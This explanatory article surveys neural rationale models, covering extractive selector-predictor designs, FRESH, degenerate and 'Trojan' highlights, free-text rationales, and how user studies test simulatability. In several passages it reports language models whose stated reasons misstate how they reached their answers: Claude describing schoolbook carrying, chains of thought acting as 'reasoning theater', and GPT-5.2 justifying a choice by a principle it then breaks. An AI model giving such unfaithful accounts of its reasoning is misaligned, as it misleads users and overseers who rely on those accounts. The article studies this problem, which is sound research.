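# Do neural rationale models explain their predictions faithfully to human users? What the user studies show

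## What is a neural rationale model, and what could it explain to a user?

A neural rationale model is a neural network that gives a reason, or rationale, along with each prediction. An extractive rationale consists of words the model selects from its input, while a free-text rationale is text the model writes itself. Most of these models classify text, such as by labeling a film review positive or negative, sorting a news story by topic, or deciding whether a passage supports a claim. Researchers build them because an ordinary neural network outputs only a label, and the millions of numbers inside it mean little to the doctor or judge who has to act on that label. A rationale should help such a person see what the prediction is based on. Researchers can test whether it does by showing people the rationales and checking whether they can then predict what the model will do.

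Consider a one-line film review invented by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." An extractive model handles it in two steps. The selector reads all thirteen words and assigns each a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). Suppose it keeps only "disappointed". The predictor then receives that single word, with the other twelve blanked out, and outputs "negative". If x is the review, m_s the selector and m_p the predictor, the whole model is

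m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means that each word gets multiplied by its 1 or 0. The user sees the full review with "disappointed" highlighted and the label "negative" beside it.

The label is wrong, because the reviewer liked the film and wanted more of it. The highlight seems to show that one gloomy word caused the error. Jacovi and Goldberg describe several uses for a highlight like this. A user could dispute the decision by arguing that the model ignored "interesting". A developer could work out whether the model picked the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, which need different fixes. Someone who doesn't know the right answer could decide how much to trust the model's. All of these uses depend on the highlight meaning what the user thinks it means.

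### How the selector learns which words to keep

Nobody tells the selector that "disappointed" is the word to keep. In the design that most later work starts from, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the training data contain texts and correct answers but no rationales. Their main test case was beer reviews, with star ratings for appearance, smell and so on, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", hence the abbreviation enc below. For a text x with correct rating y, and a selection z (a string of 1s and 0s, one per word), the cost is

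cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction loss. It measures how far the predictor's rating, based on the selected words, is from the correct rating, so it is small only when those words are enough to get the rating right. With this loss alone, the selector could keep the entire text, which would explain nothing.

The λ₁ term prevents that by adding a penalty for every word kept. The λ₂ term adds a penalty each time the selection switches on or off along the text, so ten scattered words incur a much larger penalty than one ten-word phrase. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their work on beer rationales. At that setting, the penalty is 5λ₁ for keeping "disappointed" alone (one word and two switches), 6λ₁ for "only disappointed", and 10λ₁ for "history" and "disappointed", which stand apart. They chose values of λ₁ between 0.0002 and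 0.0004, so adding a word to a phrase is worthwhile only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ₁. For comparison, their network that read whole reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

The selector is hard to train because it must either keep or drop each word, and the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters along a gradient doesn't work through an all-or-nothing choice. Trying every selection is also impractical, because even thirteen words allow 8,192 selections and the average beer review has about 145 words. Instead, the selector outputs a probability for each word, and the training procedure samples a few selections, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make selections with lower loss more likely. The predictor learns from the same samples at the same time. Together, the two minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over the selections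 that the selector might produce.

This sampling is noisy, and Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoid it in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* by training the parts separately. One network scores the words for importance, a simple rule keeps the high-scoring words, and a new predictor trains only on those words. They call the result faithful by construction because the predictor receives no other text.

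The original method did well by its own measure. On 994 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence, 96% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. A standard attention model, which weights words without discarding any, scored 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. But Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable. No term in their training objective depends on whether a person who reads the selection learns anything about the model, or on how the selector arrived at it. The precision figures measure only whether the selected words lie where a person would have looked.

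### When the model writes its reason

Selecting words works badly when the reason isn't in the text. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) give the example of a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question explain why the answer is "have fun". A human annotator supplied the missing step by writing that a hamburger with friends usually "indicates a good time".

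One could keep the two-part design here, with one network writing the rationale and another answering from the rationale alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy on commonsense questions, even with rationales written by people. A rationale written to complement a question is often not much use without it. On one version of their dataset, a network that saw only the rationale and the answer choices got 84.8% right, while a network that also saw the question got 90.4%. On a harder version, the scores were 68.6% and 80.8%.

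Most free-text models use a single network to produce both a label and an explanation from the input, and nothing forces the label to depend on the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn to label correctly and to write explanations like a human annotator's without the two skills sharing any internal processing.

Today's language models are in the same position when they explain their own answers, sometimes after giving them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined what happened inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

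Other self-explanations come before the answer, as a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out step by step. The answer can depend on this reasoning because the model processes its own earlier words as it writes. But no mask hides the question, so the model can also use it directly. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) note in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that a correct answer doesn't establish that the model relied on the steps it wrote.

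Models vary in how much they rely on their written reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence and forced an answer. They kept only cases where reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer, which are the cases where the text was most likely to matter. Even so, confidence typically jumped to its final level at a single sentence and hardly moved afterwards. The jump came after only 13–23% of the reasoning in a model from Google's Gemma family, and after 43–68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. This suggests that the early text matters but much of the later text doesn't, although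 it often reads like careful rechecking.

Whether a chain of thought reflects how the model got its answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode two large models' final answers from their internal activity well before a monitor reading the written reasoning could identify them. This gap was widest on easy recall questions, while hard science questions showed more genuine reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore sometimes a fair record of how the model got its answer, but the format doesn't guarantee it. In an extractive model, blanking out the unselected words does guarantee that the predictor receives only the selected ones.

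### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

Jacovi and Goldberg defined the two standard terms for this problem in an earlier paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and someone can always find an input that exposes the omission.

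A rationale for the film review could be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose "Iran" correlated with negative labels in the training data even more strongly than "disappointed" did. Suppose also that the selector was trained on human-written rationales, and that people avoid citing a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. The selector may then infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which then predicts the same label. In that case, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction to positive, and the user could not predict this from the sensible highlight. The highlight is unfaithful because "Iran" determined the label, even though the predictor received only "disappointed".

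Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, hold that rationales are often most useful when they resemble those of human annotators, and they design their model accordingly. Jacovi and Goldberg object that a user wants to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it. A model trained to look convincing will also look convincing when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, worse than an obviously bad one. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *ERASER* that agreement with human rationales also can't show whether the model relied on the words in the rationale.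 To test that, they propose two automatic scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are computed by rerunning the model with only the rationale and without it, respectively.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs (Hase and Bansal, 2020, *Evaluating Explainable AI*). To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers subtract the person's accuracy at predicting the model without the explanation from their accuracy with it.

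The relation between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled than their definitions suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure of faithfulness on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the observer.

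*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better at their task with these highlights because they can reject the answers that come with highlighted punctuation. They would also get better at predicting the system, since anyone who can see that a review is positive and that its commas are highlighted will correctly guess that the system output "negative". Yet users learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached that output. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's parameters is as faithful as a description can be, but it would help no one predict anything. Faithfulness and usefulness for prediction are therefore separate properties, though a gain in prediction is decent evidence of faithfulness if the test rules out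 tricks like the highlighted commas.

### What exactly does the user predict?

A user of an extractive model might try to predict the label from the rationale, the rationale from the text, or the label on a new text. Studies test different tasks among these and sometimes call them by the same name.

Someone predicting the label from the rationale sees "disappointed" and answers "negative". Jain and colleagues ran a small study of this kind, in which people did the predictor's job by trying to classify texts from the selected snippets alone. If they succeed, people and the predictor read the snippets in much the same way. That is useful to know, but the selector has already chosen the snippets by then, so the test can't distinguish a selector that reacted to "disappointed" from one that reacted to "Iran".

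To predict the rationale from the text, a person reads the whole review and says which words the selector will keep. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that an explanation is useful in practice only if people understand this step too. They showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten real decisions by a model, then asked them to match patterns of selected words to sentences before and after a small change in wording. In this small study, the students got 45 of 80 pairs right, only slightly more than the 40 or so expected from guessing.

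Predicting the label on a new text is closest to what a user needs, because the user will face reviews that differ from the ones already explained. For free-text explanations, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asks whether a model's answer and explanation logically imply how it will answer a different question. If they don't imply any answer, that question doesn't count for or against the explanation. For an extractive model, the new label depends on which words the selector keeps and what label the predictor assigns to them.

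Success at one of these predictions doesn't imply success at another. Anyone can infer "negative" from "disappointed", but that doesn't help them guess which words the selector will keep when "Iran" is changed to "Hawaii". A user might also learn that a selector always keeps the first adjective without knowing how the predictor uses it. A user can even predict the model's labels on new texts well while understanding neither part. If a sentiment model is right nine times in ten, a person who ignores the rationales and judges each review themselves will match the model about nine times in ten.

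The usual names for the experiments come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's actual output, even when that output is a mistake.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenter makes the change and the person predicts the new output, which is easier to run at scale.

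Mayne and colleagues use the same form, but with language models making the predictions, and one of their cases shows how it can catch a misleading explanation. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car can either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the model to continue straight if the men and women were swapped, but in that case it chose to swerve.

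## Does predicting only from the rationale make the rationale a faithful explanation?

One reason to answer yes is that the classifier receives only the words shown to the user. A modern network ordinarily mixes information from every word of a text into every position, so the numbers it computes for "disappointed" may also contain information from "Iran" and "short". A heat map that colours "disappointed" red therefore doesn't establish that the network relied only, or even mainly, on that word. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the text down to the rationale before the classifier processes it, so any mixing involves only words in the rationale.

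### What FRESH guarantees

FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, starts by training an ordinary classifier, the support model, on full texts. It uses this classifier only to score the importance of each word. The score can be the attention weight that the classifier gives the word, or the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the word would change the output. An extractor then keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score. Depending on the dataset, k is 10% to 30% of the text. Finally, a new classifier trains on the extracted words and the correct labels, and at test time it again receives only extracted words.

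The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Researchers dispute whether attention weights reveal what a network relies on, but even if the weights were arbitrary, the final classifier would still read only the snippet. The classifier can also be as complicated as its designers like.

A model that predicts only from the rationale can be almost as accurate as one given the full text. On long film reviews, the best version of FRESH had an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text and 0.87 for the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues. On reading-comprehension questions, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.68 with the full text. The loss was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

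What the cut guarantees can be written down exactly. Let z = m_s(x) be the selection for a text x, and let x′ be a text that differs from x only in words that z leaves out. Then z ⊙ x′ = z ⊙ x, and so

m_p(z ⊙ x′) = m_p(z ⊙ x)

An unselected word can still change the prediction by changing which other words get selected. The equation holds the selection fixed at z, but the model computes a new selection, m_s(x′), for the new text, and this may differ from z. The model's actual output on x′ is m_p(m_s(x′) ⊙ x′), which the equation doesn't constrain. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the property in the equation "certification of exclusion" and overstates it as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

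This matters when checking whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender, which is one of the uses Jain and colleagues have in mind. If no word in the highlight reveals a person's gender, the predictor can't get it from those words. But the selector takes the whole text as input and may have used gender to choose the highlight.

### One word or two

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this gap with an extreme counterexample. They start with an ordinary classifier c′ that reads the whole text, labels it positive or negative, and is as hard to interpret as any other network. A selector s′ runs c′ and keeps the first word of the text if the label is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. They then train a predictor c to reproduce the label from the selected words.

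In the film review about Iran, the user sees "Interesting" highlighted if c′ labels the review positive, and "Interesting movie" if c′ labels it negative. The predictor can ignore what these words mean and learn only that one highlighted word goes with positive and two go with negative. Its output then equals c′(x) for every text x of at least two words, so the combined model is exactly as accurate as c′, which has access to the whole text. Zheng and colleagues argue this from the construction and don't train such a model. The argument hardly needs an experiment, because a two-way label is a single bit of information and the number of highlighted words is enough to encode it.

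Neither a check on accuracy nor the penalties that Lei and colleagues place on long or scattered selections would expose the arrangement. The penalties are no higher here than for "disappointed" and "only disappointed". The equation above also holds, since the predictor receives only the one or two selected words. Under the usual standard, as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, a highlight is faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input, so "Interesting movie" counts as a faithful explanation of a negative label.

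Most users would notice a problem with "Interesting movie", so Zheng and colleagues offer a more plausible-looking version. Its selector keeps the three most positive words in the text if c′ outputs positive, and the three most negative if it outputs negative. Jacovi and Goldberg, making a related point, use a mixed review in which a customer calls a book holder "nice", "strong" and "sturdy" but also a little too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. If the label were positive, the user might see "nice", "strong" and "sturdy" highlighted. If it were negative, the user would see the complaints highlighted instead.

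Either highlight looks sensible beside its label. But neither can explain why the model chose that label for a mixed review, because the selector picked the words after c′ had already determined the label. The user would see the same three words whether c′ compared the complaints with the praise or relied on the length of the review.

With one more training step, a single network can learn to imitate c′ and s′ together, so c′ is no longer visible as a separate component. The model then has only a selector and a predictor, like any other rationale model. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector might learn the same behavior without being designed to. It reads the full text, and training rewards it for anything that helps the predictor output the correct label.

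FRESH is closer to this counterexample than its guarantee suggests. Its support model is also a full-text classifier, and the importance scores depend on how that classifier processed the text. FRESH blocks the simplest code by fixing the share of words to keep, so the length of the selection can't signal the label, but the choice of words still comes from a network that nobody can interpret.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting an unexplained rationale at face value isn't really different from accepting an ordinary network's prediction at face value. They compare the rationale to the internal vector that an image classifier computes just before its last layer. The last layer receives only that vector, yet few people would call the vector an explanation. Their conclusion seems too strong for a model whose selector only gathers evidence. People can read words, and a developer who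 sees the prediction "negative" next to the highlighted word "nice" learns which half of the model to fix. But the highlight alone doesn't show whether the selector gathered evidence or made the prediction itself and passed it on.

### What selectors learn in practice

The counterexample shows only that a rationale model can work this way. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found that some trained models come close. They use *degeneration* for selections that encode the label in trivial features such as punctuation or position. For instance, a selector might keep the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. Because the selector and predictor are trained to reduce the same loss, any code that lets the predictor recover the label lowers the loss for both.

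An "introspective" selector first predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction to pick words. On beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, this design raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that read everything. But the share of selected words that fell inside passages marked by people dropped from 86.1% to 68.4%. From a review that described a cloudy beer as "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water, the selector kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". Higher accuracy despite less relevant words is what one would expect if the selector was passing on its own answer through its choice of words.

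Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way that its reader wouldn't expect. The information might be in the position of the highlighted words, or in the number of commas they include. It might also be in what is missing. If the selector leaves out everything typical of the other classes, the predictor can choose the remaining class by default.

To find out whether trained models leave such signals, they had a separate classifier predict the model's output from each highlight's pattern of 1s and 0s, without the words. On long film reviews, where guessing gets 50%, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH. On news stories with four topics, where guessing gets 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. FRESH left the weaker signal on four of the five datasets with results for both designs,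 so training the parts separately seems to help, but it doesn't remove the signal entirely.

As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern. If people who like a film tend to save their verdict for the last line, a selector that just picks out verdicts will also produce patterns that correlate with the label.

A selector can also decide the label without any odd code, as in the earlier example where "Iran" settles the matter and the predictor receives "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *dominant selector*, and conditional probability explains why training tolerates it. On its own, "disappointed" is only a moderate clue, since people also write "not disappointed". But suppose the selector passes it on only after finding "Iran". Then

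P(negative | "disappointed" selected) ≈ P(negative | "Iran" in the text)

and this may be well above P(negative | "disappointed" in the text). The predictor trains on the words it receives, so it learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence. The loss is low and the highlight looks reasonable.

Selector and predictor can also settle on poor rationales when the selector isn't encoding the label in its choice of words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the predictor can overfit to the selector's early choices, which are close to random. Suppose the task is to rate a beer's appearance, but the first selections are mostly remarks about smell. The predictor can still do passably well, because people who like how a beer smells often like how it looks. If the selector then picks a phrase about appearance, the predictor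 does worse because it has had little training on such phrases, and the training signal pushes the selector back towards smell. The resulting rationale cites the wrong evidence, but it is more informative than a code because the predicted rating does depend on what the words about smell mean.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues argue that degenerate selections can arise even when the data is clean. Suppose a trivial feature T, such as a full stop, is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that P(positive | T) = P(positive) = 0.5. The predictor is trained only on the text that a particular selector g picks. If g picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, then P(positive | T, g) is above 0.5. The predictor learns this correlation, so the selector can improve the predictions by picking still more full stops from positive reviews, which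 strengthens the correlation. In an example that Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, a trained selector kept only "." from a positive beer review.

They also trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each review and a predictor to label the review from that text alone. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% when given the same selected text. They infer that this text contained little real sentiment and that the predictor had learned accidental patterns.

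The 95% didn't carry over to new reviews, so much of it may be memorisation. The 58% probably understates how much sentiment the fragments contained, because that classifier was trained on whole reviews. In the similar beer task of Yu, Chang and colleagues, a classifier trained on randomly highlighted words was right 65.7% of the time with 10% of the text. The 95% result still shows how readily a predictor fits meaningless selections, which is the first step in the feedback loop.

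### What the remedies fix

Yu, Chang and colleagues fight degeneration with a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to get the label from the words left out. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the complement predictor's, the selector incurs an extra penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only if the leftover words are less informative than the selected ones by at least the margin h. Selecting only a code word incurs the penalty, because all the real evidence is still in the leftover words. Adding the penalty to the introspective selector brought the share of selected words inside the marked passages back up from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.2%. On a harder version of the task with only the sentences about appearance, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 73.6% for the complement predictor, which uses only the leftover words.

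Complement control gets the evidence into the rationale but doesn't ensure that the predictor uses it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can pass on all the real evidence and still add the first word or two of the text as a signal. The remaining text then contains nothing useful, so the penalty disappears, but the predictor can still rely on the signal and ignore the evidence. The longer highlight even makes the model look more trustworthy.

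Other methods change how the two parts learn from each other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counter interlocking by adding another predictor that receives a soft weighting of the words instead of a strict keep-or-drop choice. *FR: Folded Rationalization with a Unified Encoder* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors. This lets the predictor benefit from information that the selection would otherwise block. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that sharing an encoder also remedies dominant selectors, because the two parts will then focus on similar features. FR improved agreement with human-marked rationales by up to 10.3% in F1 over earlier methods.

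The 2025 method of Liu and colleagues directly targets meaningless patterns. They train a second selector, the attacker, to pick words from each text that make the predictor output the wrong label. For example, if the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. This is harder when the predictor relies on real praise, because a negative review contains little of it. They then train the predictor to output 50/50 on whatever the attacker picks.

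A simple example shows why this should favour real evidence. Suppose the selector picks full stops from all the positive reviews and the attacker picks them from equally many negative ones. The predictor then receives full stops with a target of 1 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, so its confidence settles at 0.75. The attacker can rarely pick praise, because it seldom appears in negative reviews, so the predictor's confidence in praise can approach 1. Selecting praise therefore gives a lower loss than selecting full stops.

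In tests on beer reviews, the attacker fooled a standard predictor very often, but it fooled one with this extra training only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Agreement with human-marked rationales improved over the standard design in all nine beer settings compared, with the largest gain from 48.8 to 57.8 on a 100-point F1 scale. Adding the attacker to FR raised its score in the same setting from 50.8 to 57.7, which suggests that a shared encoder doesn't remove all the meaningless patterns by itself.

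Current training methods can thus remove many of the absurd-looking selections and make the two parts less likely to get stuck on poor ones. A dominant selector is harder to eliminate. "Disappointed" is more common in negative reviews, so it survives the attack, and a selector can still pass it to the predictor because of "Iran". The same is true of the version of the counterexample that picks sentiment words. Most of the reported gains are also in overlap with words that people marked. This overlap measures plausibility, so a selector could score well by picking sensible words that don't reveal the basis for its decision.

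### Predicting first and explaining afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to what users assume about a highlight. A user may take it for a summary that the model made before reaching a decision, or for evidence that the model picked to support a decision it had already reached. A selector trained on the task can reach a decision before it picks the highlight, even in a model that appears to summarise because it selects first and predicts second. The highlight is then neither a neutral summary nor an account of what led to the decision. A selector with no access to the task could produce a true summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model with such a selector.

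They instead propose a *predict-select-verify* design, in which the predictor first labels the full text, the selector then picks some words, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can't cause the decision, because it acts after the decision is made. Accuracy doesn't suffer either, since the label comes from the whole text. The user is guaranteed that the highlighted words are enough to support the label, but not that they are all the predictor used.

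Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the predictor on text with words removed, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including randomly highlighted texts in the training data. More fundamentally, Zheng and colleagues want the selector to collect evidence without bias before any decision is made, and they would rather make it interpretable than move it to the end.

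Brinner and Zarrieß also let the classifier read the whole text. Their single network labels the text and, in the same pass, scores how strongly each word supports each class. Training adjusts the scores so that the network predicts the right label from the high-scoring words but not from the remaining words. It never trains the classifier on these cut-down texts, so the scores can't determine the label. On film reviews, the network's classification F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for a standard classifier and 0.930 for the original two-part design.

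Brinner and Zarrieß are right that this completely bypasses the dominant selector and interlocking problems. But it also gives up the two-part design's only guarantee, that unselected words can't directly affect the label. The highlight's faithfulness therefore has to be measured for each model. They also caution that word scores aren't a complete description of how a model reasons.

### When the rationale is new text

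For rationales that a model writes, the equivalent of the two-part design is a pipeline, in which one network writes the rationale and a second answers from it alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared this with a joint model that outputs both the answer and the rationale. Each network was a version of the language model T5 with 220 million parameters, so the pipeline had twice as many parameters as the joint model. Like FRESH, the pipeline guaranteed that anything the second network received about the question had passed through text that a user could read.

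Even so, the pipeline produced worse rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained an answering network on human-written rationales, then tested it on rationales from different sources.

| Dataset | Written by people | Written by the joint model | Written by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, 3 choices | 84.8% | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Commonsense questions, 5 choices | 68.6% | 53.2% | 45.5% |
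| Does one sentence follow from another? | 97.7% | 90.5% | 89.1% |

*Share of correct answers by a network that saw the rationale but not the question, from Wiegreffe and colleagues.*

On the three-choice questions, a network given both the question and the pipeline's rationale scored 12.1 points lower than one given only the question. The joint model's rationales lowered the score by 6.2 points, while human rationales raised it by 21.3.

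Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this happens because a rationale supports a particular answer, so the network that writes it has to choose an answer implicitly, but in the pipeline this network was never trained on answers. It is in effect a hidden classifier like the one in the counterexample, except that it classifies badly. The guarantee also has the same gap as in the counterexample. "A hamburger with friends indicates a good time" may lead the second network to predict "have fun", but the first network may have written that sentence because of a cue in the question that the sentence doesn't mention.

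The joint model doesn't guarantee faithful rationales, so Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that its answers and rationales at least depend on the same things. One test adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input. If the noise changed the answers but left the rationales just as good, the two would be unlikely to come from closely linked processes. Instead, both got worse at about the same noise level. On the three-choice questions, accuracy fell most sharply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and the quality of the rationales was lowest at 20. For the question about the hamburger, the model answered "have fun" with a passable reason at every noise level up to 15. At 20, it produced fragments of the question and the statement that a hamburger is a hamburger.

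The other test checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank the input words by their influence on the answer, removed the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model. This hurt the rationales more than removing random words did. Removing the words that mattered most for the rationale also hurt the answers. Both results held on all three datasets.

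Wiegreffe and colleagues present these as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness. A model could pass the tests even if its answers and rationales were not closely linked. Enough noise will ruin any task that depends on reading the question, and two unrelated skills would both need the words "hamburger" and "friends", one to choose "have fun" and the other to write a believable reason for it. The tests also measure whether a rationale helps another network find the *correct* answer, not whether it helps someone predict the model's own answer when that answer is wrong.

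### How far the guarantee reaches

Only designs that hide the original text from the predictor guarantee that the prediction is based on the rationale alone. Jain and colleagues know which part of a document FRESH used for a classification, but they write that the method "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected". They also say they don't clearly understand how the final classifier uses the rationale.

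The guarantee is still useful, since a predictor that received only "disappointed" can't have compared it with "interesting". But to work out what would happen if "Iran" became "Hawaii", a user has to predict what the selector would choose from the full new sentence. Even when Zheng and colleagues only replaced single words with near-synonyms, the selection changed around 30% of the time, although the label stayed the same.

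## How do researchers test whether an explanation lets people predict a model?

The obvious test is to show people inputs with a model's explanations, ask what the model output for each one, and count the right answers. But people can do well on this test without using the explanations, because they can often work out the correct label themselves and an accurate model usually outputs that label.

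### How to score 90% while ignoring the explanations

If a sentiment model is right 90% of the time, a user who ignores the highlights but judges every review correctly will predict the model's output on 90 out of 100 reviews. The user will be wrong about the 10 that the model mislabeled, where a correct prediction would have been most useful.

Users who misjudge some reviews also do well. Let a be the model's accuracy and h the user's own accuracy, and suppose their mistakes are unrelated. With only two labels, the user's guess matches the model's output when both are right or both are wrong, so

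match rate = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

For a = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the match rate is 74%, again with no help from the explanations.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) argue that in simulation tests in general, it is hard to make sure that people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. They therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness directly as well.

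Researchers usually respond by subtracting a baseline, which is people's score without explanations. A user who gets 90% by relying entirely on their own judgment gets the same score with explanations, so the gain is zero. World knowledge still contributes to both scores, but it is no longer credited to the explanation.

Subtraction alone leaves two problems. A user who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, and an explanation that exposed half of the model's mistakes would add only 5, which a small study could easily miss. An explanation can also improve the user's judgment of the review without helping them understand the model. If highlighting a telling phrase raises h from 0.7 to 0.9, the match rate goes from 66% to 82%. The user is still only guessing the true label, but the increase could be mistaken for a better understanding of the model.

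Balancing the test items deals with both problems. The experimenter picks reviews so that the model is right on half of them. The user who always knows the true label now matches the model on 50 reviews out of 100, the same as random guessing. Setting a = 0.5 in the formula gives 0.5 for every value of h, so judging the reviews better no longer helps. An explanation that exposes half of the model's mistakes now raises the score from 50% to 75%.

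Balancing the items makes the model wrong on half of them, and nobody would deploy a model with that error rate. A score on balanced items measures whether people can tell the model's mistakes from its successes, but it doesn't estimate how often they would predict the model correctly in ordinary use.

### The two procedures, phase by phase

Hase and Bansal combined a baseline and balancing with two other controls. Their forward test has four phases:

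1. Users study 16 examples, each with the true label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations for those inputs.

The change in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4 is the measured effect of the explanations.

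The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, users see 32 inputs (16 if time is short), each with its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version. They predict the model's output on the edited version. In the second, they repeat the task on the same inputs but also see an explanation of the model's prediction on the original. For film reviews, a program makes the edits by replacing up to about five words with others that have similar numerical representations. The choice of edits matters a good deal when the explanation is free text.

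Researchers test users on different items from the ones they explain because many explanations give away the model's answer. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with an estimate of the model's output, so users who saw one for a test item could read the answer off it. Free-text rationales can also reveal the label. In the counterfactual test, users see the explanation while they answer, but it explains the original input, whose prediction they already know.

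Hase and Bansal balanced the two tests differently. The forward test had equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In the counterfactual test, each edited input had a 50% chance of getting the same prediction as the original, so a user who always repeated the original prediction would score about 50%. Hase and Bansal also checked that users understood the balancing, so nobody should have assumed that the model was usually right.

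The last control is that users must answer every item, because letting them skip items would make narrow explanations look better than they are. Suppose an explanation gives a precise rule that covers only two of ten test items. A user who can skip items could answer only those two correctly and score 100%. If the same user had to answer all ten, they would get about four of the other eight right by guessing and score about 60%.

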